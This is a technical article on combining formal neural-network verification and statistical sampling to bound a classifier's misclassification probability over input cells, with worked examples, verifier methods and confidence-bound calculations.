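# Formal verification and statistical sampling for the misclassification probability of an input cell

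## Input cells and the two questions asked about each

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a traffic sign, computes a score for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest score. Anyone who wants to put a classifier into a vehicle or a medical device needs to know how often its output will be wrong in use. The usual evidence is the error rate on a set of labelled test inputs, but a few thousand inputs are too few to support a claim such as one error in a million. A network's output also sometimes changes when the input changes by less than a person would notice, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence that the network will classify nearly identical images correctly.

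Some reliability models divide the input space into small boxes instead of using single test points. They add up the network's error rates in the boxes, weighting each by how often inputs from that box occur in use. The error rate for a box can come from formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof about every input in the box, or from statistics on inputs drawn from it at random.

### Cells, weights and the sum

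A *cell* is one such box, and all inputs in it are assumed to have the same correct label. The cells do not overlap and together they cover the input space. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that the classifier will meet in use, a notion from software engineering. The *cell weight*, Op_i, is the probability that the next input in use falls in cell i. The *cell misclassification probability*, λ_i, is the probability that the network misclassifies an input drawn at random from cell i. Since every input falls in exactly one cell, the *overall misclassification probability* is

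λ = Σ Op_i λ_i,

with the sum running over all cells. This is the law of total probability and involves no approximation. The difficulties are all in finding the Op_i and the λ_i.

Every cell needs a misclassification probability because a cell without one could contribute anything from zero to its whole weight. Counting faulty cells isn't enough, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

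The weights matter as much as the error probabilities. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with sets of tasks in place of boxes. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Its weighted score is about 87% if nine tenths of the questions in use resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, but about 59% if the proportions are reversed. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the same structure for teams of language-model agents, with disjoint groups of tasks and a probability for each group.

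### The model of Zhao and colleagues

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) weighted a network's errors by the operational profile and equated the result with the probability of failure on demand, a standard measure for safety equipment that acts only when called upon. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) set out the version with cells, which is the sum above, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended it to robots and larger image problems.

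Both papers call λ_i the "unastuteness" of a cell. A network is robust in a region if it gives the same answer throughout, and astute if that answer is also correct. The distinction matters for reliability because a network that outputs "dog" for every image is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

Their main example is a challenge problem from Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in the unit square, each point has one of two labels, and the distribution that generated the points is unknown. The method has four steps.

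1. Cut up the input space. The closest two training points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences. Zhao and colleagues chose cells of side 0.004, just below that, so that no cell could hold two training points with different labels. This gives 250 by 250, or 62,500, cells.
2. Estimate the weights. They fitted a smooth density to the training points and multiplied its value at each cell's centre by the cell's area.
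3. Estimate each λ_i. They used simple Monte Carlo, which means drawing independent random inputs from the cell and counting the share that the network misclassifies.
4. Add up the products, carrying the uncertainty of the estimates along.

The third step needs a correct label for each cell, which can be hard to determine. A cell that contains training points takes their label. A cell without any takes the label that the network most often gives to random inputs from the cell, on the strong assumption that the network does better than chance everywhere. If the network is wrong across most of such a cell, the cell gets the wrong label and then appears nearly free of errors. If a cell turns out to contain points with different labels, the model sets λ_i to 1.

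In the unit-square example, the plain average of λ_i over all cells was 0.0030 and the weighted sum λ was 0.0049. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the border between the classes, which runs near the middle of the square, where errors are common and inputs are dense. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, weighting instead lowered their average from 0.107 to 0.037.

Neither paper could partition the full input space for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, partitioned that compressed space, kept only the most heavily weighted cells, and examined boxes of pixel values around samples from those cells. Dong and colleagues instead drew a limited number of boxes at random and took a weighted average. The boxes don't tile the pixel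 space in either case, so the image results are averages over regions near realistic images, not the exact sum. To estimate λ_i for these boxes, both papers switched from simple Monte Carlo to multilevel splitting, a sampling method for rare events.

Both papers suggest that λ_i could come from formal verification, using a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region. Neither reports running one for this purpose. They say the region that a verifier can prove safe will probably be smaller than a cell, and propose setting λ_i conservatively from the share of the cell that the proved region covers. As printed, λ_i equals that share, which looks like a mistake, because if inputs are uniformly distributed and the proof covers 80% of a cell, λ_i is at most 20%.

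Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did run such a tool in a related project, *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*. They computed bounds on every path an underwater vehicle could take from a small box of starting states, and weighted the results by how likely each start was. However, their networks were controllers rather than classifiers.

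### Whether an error exists, and how likely one is

A verifier and a sampler answer different questions about a cell. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) compares the existence question, whether the cell contains any misclassified input, with the probability question, what proportion of the cell's inputs the network misclassifies. Answering the probability question also requires a *within-cell distribution*, which describes how inputs are spread inside the cell.

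In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues argued for asking how probable errors are. They pointed out that a verifier that has found one error gives no idea of how common errors are, and that proving there are none can take a great deal of computation. They also thought that most applications tolerate some risk, so a probability below a threshold is enough. They acknowledged that a sampler that finds no error can support only a statistical claim that errors are rare, not a proof that there are none.

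A reliability sum requires the misclassification probability λ_i of each cell. Knowing whether a cell contains any misclassified input is still useful, and a cell small enough to solve by hand shows how far this answer determines λ_i.

### A cell with an exact answer

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and a cell in which both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Inputs are uniform over the cell. Write ReLU(z) for the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a common building block of neural networks. The correct class gets the score

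c − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1),

where c is a fixed number, and the only other class always gets 0. The *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is then the expression above. At most one of the two ReLU terms differs from zero, and together they equal the distance between x1 and x2. So the margin is c − |x1 − x2|, and the network errs wherever the two inputs differ by more than c.

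Drawn on paper, the cell is a square of side 0.2. The network is right in a band along the diagonal where x1 equals x2. It is wrong in two right-angled triangles at the opposite corners, each with two sides of length 0.2 − c. Put together, the triangles make a square with area (0.2 − c)². Dividing by the area of the cell, 0.2², gives

λ_i = (1 − c/0.2)² for c between 0 and 0.2, and λ_i = 0 for any larger c.

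Three settings of c cover the cases of interest.

| c | Smallest margin in the cell | Does an error exist? | λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | No | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | Yes | 0.0625 (6.25%) |
| 0.1998 | −0.0002 | Yes | 0.000001 (one in a million) |

With c = 0.3, a correct verifier that runs to completion reports the cell as *verified*. The cell contains no misclassified inputs, so λ_i is exactly zero for every within-cell distribution.

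With the other two settings the verdict is *violated*, although their values of λ_i differ by a factor of 62,500. In both cases the verifier can return a *counterexample*, a specific input in the cell that the network misclassifies. Suppose the cell has a weight of 0.01 and the requirement is at most one error in 10,000 inputs overall. With c = 0.15, this cell alone contributes 0.000625 to the overall error probability, which violates the requirement. With c = 0.1998, it contributes a negligible 0.00000001.

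A counterexample shows that λ_i is above zero if it is strict, meaning that its margin is negative rather than zero. The score of a network like this one is a continuous function of its inputs, so the margin is also negative at nearby points. Those inside the cell fill some volume, which has positive probability under a uniform distribution. For c = 0.1998, the worst input is the corner where x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. Moving each coordinate by less than 0.0001 cannot bring the margin up to zero, so a square of side 0.0001 in that corner consists of errors. The square fills one four-millionth of the cell, which is a valid lower bound on λ_i and a quarter of the true value. In a cell with hundreds of inputs, the same reasoning would usually give a bound too small to be useful.

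The inequality must be strict because of ties. At c = 0.2, the margin is zero at two corners and positive everywhere else. Webb and colleagues count a zero margin as a violation, so a violation exists by their definition, but its probability is zero because two points have no area.

The misclassification probability also depends on how inputs are distributed within the cell. Suppose that x1 and x2 are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels and that only the overall lighting varies, so that the two are always equal. Then the network never errs in use, even with c = 0.15, although counterexamples fill a sixteenth of the cell. Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within the cell, arguing that variation within such a small region is mostly noise. They accept that a real safety argument would have to justify this assumption.

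### Assumptions that both approaches share

Proof and sampling both compare the network's output with the single label assigned to the cell, so neither can correct a wrong label. If part of the cell belongs to another class, even a valid proof certifies errors in that part as correct answers.

The best support for one label per cell comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020). In four image collections, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Robustness tests typically alter pixels by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. A collection of house numbers contained a duplicated image with more than one label, and Yang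 and colleagues had to set aside three of its 73,257 examples before the classes separated clearly.

As they note, these are measurements of finite samples from the underlying distributions. More data can reduce the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled points but never increase it, so a cell size that looks safe today may later prove too large. Dong and colleagues recommend re-estimating the distance as labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells if it changes much. The unit square seems to me a harder case than photographs, because nothing guarantees a gap between its two classes. Without a gap, some cells must straddle the border however small they are. In some problems, competent people label the same image differently, so there is no single correct label.

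The other shared assumption is that the cell weights are known. In practice they are estimated from data that may not resemble future use. Training sets are often balanced across classes so that the network learns the rare ones too, and a density fitted to such a set overstates how often rare inputs occur. Records from operation would be better, and they are easier to collect because they don't need labels. An error in the weights carries over into λ even if every λ_i is exact.

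## How a verifier reaches a verdict on a cell

Once a cell has a label, the verdict depends on the lowest margin that the network produces anywhere in the cell. If this minimum is positive, the network classifies every input in the cell correctly, and if it is negative, the cell contains an error. Finding the exact minimum can take a very long time, so a verifier starts with a lower bound, a number that provably does not exceed the minimum. A positive lower bound proves that the cell contains no errors, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

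The verifier receives the cell as a lower and an upper limit on each input, here 0.4 and 0.6 for both x1 and x2, and the label as a condition on the scores. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, a file in a standard format specifies what counts as a counterexample, and the verifier must find one or prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems much like a list of cells, with 1,080 boxes of 30 inputs each. The network must give the same fixed label throughout each box. Each box encloses the numerical encodings of many rewordings of one sentence, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human.

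### Passing intervals through the layers

The simplest way to get a lower bound is to compute an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The lowest sum uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight, and the highest sum uses the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval for its output.

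In the example cell, x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so does x2 − x1. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 0.2. The margin is c minus the sum of the two outputs, so it is at least c − 0.4. With c = 0.3, this lower bound is −0.1, which is negative, so the cell remains unresolved.

The true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because it subtracts 0.2 for each ReLU term, although the two terms reach 0.2 only in opposite corners of the cell. An interval gives the range of a neuron's values but not which inputs produce them. In a deep network, this loss of information builds up from layer to layer.

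### Straight lines in place of ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that can reach a given ReLU in the cell. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. In both cases it is already a straight line over the range that matters. Only an *unstable* neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs an approximation. CROWN encloses it between two lines:

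a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any fixed slope a between 0 and 1.

The method then works backwards from the margin. CROWN replaces each ReLU that lowers the margin with its upper line and each ReLU that raises the margin with its lower line, so the result never exceeds the true margin. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the inputs. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients show which one. Zhang and colleagues also recommend bounding the difference between two classes' scores directly, because bounding each score separately would again combine values that no single input produces.

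In the example, both ReLU terms have l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, and both lower the margin. Their upper lines, (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.1 and (x2 − x1)/2 + 0.1, sum to 0.2 because the x1 and x2 terms cancel. The margin is therefore at least c − 0.2, which is its exact minimum. With c = 0.3, CROWN verifies the cell immediately.

Lines are rarely this accurate, and their accuracy depends heavily on the slope a. If the network added the second ReLU term instead of subtracting it, the margin would be c − ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which equals c − (x1 − x2). With c = 0.3, its minimum is again 0.1, but the second term now needs a lower line. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here the rule gives a = 1 and a lower bound of −0.1, while a = 0 would give the true minimum of 0.1.

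Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the best one. A later version, α-CROWN, does this by gradient ascent, adjusting all the slopes in small steps that raise the lower bound. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) describes both versions for networks used in running electricity grids.

### Splitting a neuron into two cases

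If the best available bound is still negative, the verifier runs the network on the input where the bound is lowest. A misclassification there is a counterexample and ends the search. If the network classifies the input correctly, the bound may be negative only because it is loose, so the verifier divides the problem into cases, a procedure called *branch and bound*. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual form, in which the verifier picks one unstable neuron and splits on the sign of its input. In the active case the input is positive and the ReLU returns it unchanged, and in the inactive case the input is negative and the ReLU returns 0. Neither case needs an approximation for that neuron, so the bounds usually improve. The verifier repeats the procedure on every case that is still open.

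In the example with c = 0.3, interval bounds alone gave a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin. The verifier can then split the cell on the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs at most 0.2 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Where x1 − x2 ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs at most 0.2 and the first outputs 0, so the bound is the same. The verdict is "verified" because both cases have a positive bound and together they cover the cell.

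With c = 0.15, CROWN's lower bound is −0.05 everywhere in the cell, so it doesn't show where to look for an error. If the verifier tests the centre of the cell, it finds a margin of 0.15 and no error. After the split, the margin in the active case is exactly 0.15 − (x1 − x2), which is lowest in the corner where x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. The margin there is −0.05, so the network misclassifies that point and the verdict is "violated".

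| c | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from lines | Lower bound after one split | Verdict | λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Verified | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Violated | 0.0625 |
| 0.1998 | −0.2002 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 | Violated | 0.000001 |

With c = 0.1998, the verifier takes the same steps as with c = 0.15 and returns the same corner as a counterexample, although errors are 62,500 times rarer. Most verifiers would find that corner before computing bounds, because they first run an attack, a search that changes the input step by step to lower the margin. From any starting point with x1 above x2, this search raises x1 and lowers x2 until it reaches the corner. Random sampling would find an error only once in a million draws. The speed at which a verifier finds a counterexample therefore does not indicate how common errors are.

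Fukuda and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, a network with two inputs whose output must stay above −2.5. The first bound, −2.7, is a false alarm. One split gives bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, both also false alarms. Splitting these gives four cases: two verified with bounds of 0.23 and 0.24, one still open at −0.75, and one at −2 with a real counterexample. Their contribution is to have the verifier first examine the cases with the lowest bounds and the most splits behind them. This made verification up to 24.7 times faster on their test problems. The search order can help much only in cells that contain an error, because a proof has to cover every case.

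A verifier can also cut the cell itself into smaller boxes. With c = 0.3 and interval bounds, halving the range of x1 raises the lower bound from −0.1 to 0, which is not enough. Halving the range of x2 as well gives four boxes, each with a lower bound of 0.1. The example therefore needs four boxes, compared with two neuron cases. Cutting input ranges works well when there are few inputs but is impractical for images, since halving each of 784 pixel ranges once would produce 2^784 boxes.

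### Exact answers and their worst case

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion. Better bounds close many branches early, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Zhang and colleagues credit *Reluplex* (2017) with the result that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

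One of the competition's sets of test problems, built on 3-SAT, shows why. 3-SAT is a standard hard puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned such puzzles into networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every condition. The second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out answers that are partly true and partly false. An input therefore solves the puzzle if it makes the first output at least 1 and the second not positive. A verifier that was fast on all networks would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

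This describes the worst case, and small cells are usually far from it. The narrower the cell, the fewer neurons change sign within it. If none do, the network is linear throughout the cell, and a single pass of CROWN gives the exact minimum. *Reluplex* also benefits from splitting neurons only when necessary. It extends the simplex algorithm, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), *Reluplex* temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It may have to split some neurons to guarantee that it finishes, but often it doesn't need to.

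A *complete* verifier settles every cell if it has enough time. Branch and bound on neurons is complete for ReLU networks because there are finitely many cases and the network is linear in each final case. It isn't complete in the same sense for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because no finite number of splits makes them linear on every piece. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of the verifier PyRAT that claims completeness only for ReLU-based networks.

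An *incomplete* verifier computes its bounds and stops. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline for the 2026 competition, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and reports "unknown" if none of them produces a counterexample or a proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Branch and bound therefore matters mostly for proofs, and only a proof can lower the upper bound on λ_i.

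Even a complete verifier can run out of time before it reaches a verdict. Kaulen gave the winning program 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers, and it left between 1.3% and 14.3% of the images unresolved, depending on the network.

### The leading verifiers and the networks they handle

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. It combines α-CROWN with branch and bound on graphics processors. The β refers to a technique that uses the condition from each split, such as "this neuron's input is positive", when calculating the bounds. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a commercial optimisation program.

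Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second in 2026. It uses much the same techniques, and its developers had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT came third in both years. It passes zonotopes through the network instead of intervals. Zonotopes are many-sided shapes that preserve linear relations between neurons. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. It borrows a technique from 3-SAT solvers, learning from each dead end which combinations of cases to avoid.

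These programs cover most of the standard building blocks. α,β-CROWN handles convolutional layers (the usual kind for images), recurrent networks and transformers, along with functions such as tanh and sigmoid. What limits them is scale, meaning the number of weights, the number of inputs and the width of the box. Typical problems in the competition include:

- aircraft collision avoidance, with 5 inputs and about 13,000 weights;
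- small colour photographs, with 3,072 inputs and up to 3.8 million weights;
- two vision transformers of two or three layers, with about 70,000 weights and an accuracy of around 60% on ordinary images.

A few networks are much larger, such as an image classifier with 138 million weights. The number of weights alone doesn't determine whether verification is practical, since the competition also includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. Zhao and colleagues' example on the unit square also has two inputs, and its cells are tiny, so it looks like a good candidate for verification.

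### What each verdict implies for λ_i

A "verified" verdict justifies setting λ_i to 0 only if it is a proof, and not every program in the competition produces one. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, estimates the range of the outputs from sampled points and an optimisation search, and its author calls its "no counterexample" results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, from Vanderbilt University, normally computes proofs, but for larger networks it has an alternative mode with only probabilistic guarantees. A cell that passed under SobolBox or NNV's probabilistic mode needs its own error probability in a reliability sum, because entering 0 would overstate the evidence.

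If the counterexample is strict and inputs are uniformly distributed, the verdict "violated" means that λ_i is greater than 0 and at most 1. The upper bound is 1 because the verifier stops at its first counterexample without examining the rest of the cell. If the verdict is "unresolved", λ_i can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

So for an upper bound on the overall misclassification probability, a violated cell counts the same as an unresolved one. The example cell, with weight 0.01 and c = 0.1998, truly contributes 0.00000001, but after the verdict "violated" a cautious assessor has to allow for 0.01, a million times more. The counterexample is useful to an engineer who wants to retrain the network, but it hardly narrows the possible range of λ_i.

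### Cells that are only partly verified

A verifier that fails on a whole cell may still succeed on a smaller box inside it. The conservative value for λ_i is then the share of the cell outside the box, not the share inside it that Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues printed. For a proved box of side s in a cell of side ε with d inputs, uniformly distributed,

λ_i ≤ 1 − (s/ε)^d.

In the example cell with c = 0.15, a box around the centre contains no errors if its side is less than 0.15. The bound is then just over 1 − (0.15/0.2)² = 0.4375, about seven times the true value of 0.0625. With c = 0.1998, the box can be almost as large as the cell, and the bound is about 0.002, which is far below 1 but still about 2,000 times the true value. The bound is loose because a square box covers only part of the diagonal band where the network is right.

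With more inputs, the bound quickly loses its value:

| Inputs (d) | s = 0.9ε | s = 0.99ε | s = 0.999ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 1.00 | 0.9996 | 0.54 |
| 3,072 (a small colour photograph) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With s = 0.999ε, each input has a one in a thousand chance of falling outside the proved range. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so the chance that at least one falls outside is 54%. The proved box would have to reach about 99.999% of the cell's width in every direction to bring the bound down to 1%.

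Proofs for images rarely come close to that. Dong and colleagues used cells that extend 0.3 in each direction from the central image on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On one four-layer MNIST network, the boxes that Zhang and colleagues could prove with CROWN extended 0.01 on average. A box of that size in one of the MNIST cells gives a bound that differs from 1 only after more than a thousand decimal places. Verifiers and training methods have improved since 2018, but the boxes they can prove are still smaller than these cells. Kaulen trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to make proofs easier, and α,β-CROWN proved boxes extending 0.03, less than a third of the width of Dong and colleagues' cells, for only about 35% of the test images.

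The slip in the printed rule also becomes dangerous in high dimensions. For an MNIST cell with s = 0.9ε, the printed rule gives λ_i as about 10^−36, a practically perfect score, while the proof allows almost any error probability. The slip doesn't affect either paper's results, which come from sampling.

A verifier can improve on a single verified box by repeatedly cutting the cell and adding up the volumes of all the boxes it verifies. Verifiers that bound the probability itself build on this idea. For c = 0.15, cutting the example cell into quarters and applying CROWN to each verifies the two quarters on the diagonal, which gives λ_i ≤ 0.5. This is slightly looser than the bound from the central box, but further cuts bring it arbitrarily close to 0.0625. With hundreds of inputs, brute-force cutting produces far too many boxes to be practical.

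## Random sampling in a cell and the bounds it supports

Sampling can provide an upper limit on λ_i, which a counterexample does not. If an assessor draws n inputs by simple Monte Carlo and the network misclassifies k of them, the estimate of λ_i is k/n.

Over many repetitions the estimate averages out at λ_i, and its variance is

λ_i(1 − λ_i)/n.

The formula does not depend on the number of weights in the network or the number of inputs. Each draw ends in an error or a correct answer, so a cell with 3,072 pixel values needs no more draws than a cell with two inputs and the same λ_i. A larger network only slows each *forward pass* (one evaluation of the network on one input). Sampling also works without access to the weights.

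In the example cell with c = 0.15, where λ_i is 0.0625, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.0077 with 1,000 draws and 0.0024 with 10,000.

### Why rare errors are expensive to measure

An uncertainty of 0.0024 is small next to 0.0625 but enormous next to one in a million. To get a standard deviation of δ times λ_i, the assessor needs

n = (1 − λ_i)/(λ_i δ²), or about 1/(λ_i δ²) when λ_i is small.

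For δ = 10%, that means 1,500 forward passes with c = 0.15 and 100 million with c = 0.1998. Relative precision depends on how many errors the sample contains, and a precision of 10% requires about 100 errors. Multilevel splitting, covered in the next section, is designed to avoid needing so many passes.

An assessor often needs to know only that λ_i lies below some limit, not its value to within 10%. This takes less sampling, but it requires a bound that is valid when the sample contains few or no errors.

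### The variance formula when no error turns up

Zhao et al. and Dong et al. put the observed share of errors into the variance formula, with n − 1 in place of n, and use the result to calculate the variance of λ. They then treat λ as normally distributed, so a 95% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations.

If k = 0, the estimate and its variance are both zero. Ten error-free draws then give the same result as ten million, and the cell enters the model as if a verifier had proved it safe. The uncertainty about the cell's weight also has no effect, because the formula multiplies it by zero.

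How much this matters depends on the whole sample. The variance estimate is too low in cells that happen to show no errors and too high in cells that show more than their share, and on average it is correct. In the unit-square example, with 62,500 cells and plenty of errors near the border between the classes, these mistakes should largely cancel. Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. (The variance they print, 0.000004, reproduces that bound only as a standard deviation, so the column is probably mislabelled.)

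The formula fails when errors are rare in every cell. If a network made no errors in any cell's sample, its upper bound would be exactly zero, and safety arguments are most likely to be attempted for networks this good. For images, neither paper includes a variance for individual cells. Zhao and colleagues omitted it because the splitting estimator they borrowed did not provide one, and Dong and colleagues assumed it was negligible compared with the uncertainty from examining only some of the cells.

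### The exact binomial bound

If λ_i equals p, the chance of n draws without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% *upper confidence bound* is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

A bound of 0.001 requires 2,995 error-free draws, a bound of 0.0001 requires 29,956, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. When a sample of n draws contains k errors, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which a single function call can compute as the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

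The table compares the two bounds for 30,000 draws.

| Errors seen | Estimate | 95% bound, normal approximation | 95% bound, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00010 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 0.00033 | 0.00051 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |

The choice of bound hardly matters when a sample contains 100 errors, but it does when there are none or only one. If λ_i is exactly 0.0001, the normal bound falls below the true value in about 20% of samples, instead of the intended 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates controllers trained by trial and error, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for this reason. It also states that the guarantee holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution.

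The "95%" means that, for any fixed λ_i, at most 5% of repeated samples give a bound below λ_i. This is a property of the procedure, so it does not imply a 95% probability that λ_i lies below the bound from one particular sample.

In the example cell with c = 0.1998, a sample of 30,000 contains no error about 97% of the time. The normal approximation then wrongly gives zero. The exact bound is 0.0001, which is correct but 100 times the true value. With c = 0.3, the sample never contains an error and the exact bound is also 0.0001, so sampling at this scale cannot distinguish a cell with rare errors from one with none. With c = 0.15, 30,000 draws estimate λ_i to within about 0.003 of its true value, 0.0625.

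Many published methods use more general inequalities in place of the exact bound. Zhao's 2025 guide lists 15 estimators. Six build on simple Monte Carlo, and several of those add Hoeffding's or Chernoff's inequality to get a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not use the small variance of a rare event. Reaching a 95% bound of 0.0001 from an error-free sample therefore takes about 150 million draws with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 29,956 with the exact bound.

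For cells that contain no training data, Zhao and colleagues take the network's most frequent answer as the label. Using the same draws to choose the label and count the errors can make the estimated error share too low. The standard remedy is to pick the most frequent output from one sample and compute the bound from a fresh one. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of systems that recognise altered copies of images, uses this method.

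### What a prior adds

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior probability distribution for λ_i and updates it with the sample. A Beta prior with parameters a and b makes the update easy, because after k errors in n draws the resulting distribution is also Beta, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Its mean and variance are above zero even when k = 0, so they could replace the two zeros in the sum of Zhao and colleagues.

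The answer then depends on the prior, heavily so when the sample contains no errors. For 30,000 error-free draws:

| Prior for λ_i | Updated mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (a = b = 1) | 0.000033 | 0.00010 |
| Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) | 0.000017 | 0.000064 |
| Strong belief in rare errors (a = 1, b = 1,000,000) | 0.00000097 | 0.0000029 |
| Half the probability on exactly zero, the rest uniform | 0.000000001 | 0 |

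The uniform prior gives almost the same bound as the exact binomial method. The third prior is equivalent to a million earlier draws without an error, so about 97% of the evidence comes from the prior. The last prior gives even odds that the cell is free of errors. After 30,000 draws without an error, that probability rises to 99.997%, even though the cell does contain errors at c = 0.1998. This happens because the uniform part of the prior gives so little weight to error probabilities near one in a million that an error-free cell becomes the only plausible explanation for a clean sample.

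Zhao and colleagues mention Bayesian methods for conventional software, including some that start from a belief that the software may be perfect, but think the necessary prior knowledge is hard to obtain for neural networks. Without such knowledge, an assessor gains little from these methods over the exact bound. Anyone who claims to have it should state the prior, so that others can see how much of the result comes from the sample.

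### Tests that stop once the question is settled

The exact bound assumes that the assessor fixed n in advance. Suppose the assessor wants a bound of 0.0001 and finds one error in the first 29,956 draws. The assessor could extend the sample to about 47,400 draws, which would support the bound if no more errors appeared. But if λ_i is really 0.0001, the chance of passing at either the first or the second attempt is 7.6%, not 5%, and further extensions increase it. A *sequential test* allows for such repeated checks from the start.

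*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of this kind, PROVERO. The user supplies a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an acceptable error probability, say 1%. If λ_i is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 99%. If λ_i is above θ + η, it returns "no" with the same guarantee. There is no guarantee for values in between.

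PROVERO starts by comparing widely separated probabilities, because telling them apart takes few draws. It first checks whether λ_i is far below θ, then whether it is far above θ + η. If neither check is conclusive, it moves the comparison points halfway towards the threshold and tries again. It divides the acceptable error probability equally among all the checks it might run, so the total stays within the limit. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and a true probability of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws. Estimating the probability to within the tolerance with a fixed sample would take 55 million.

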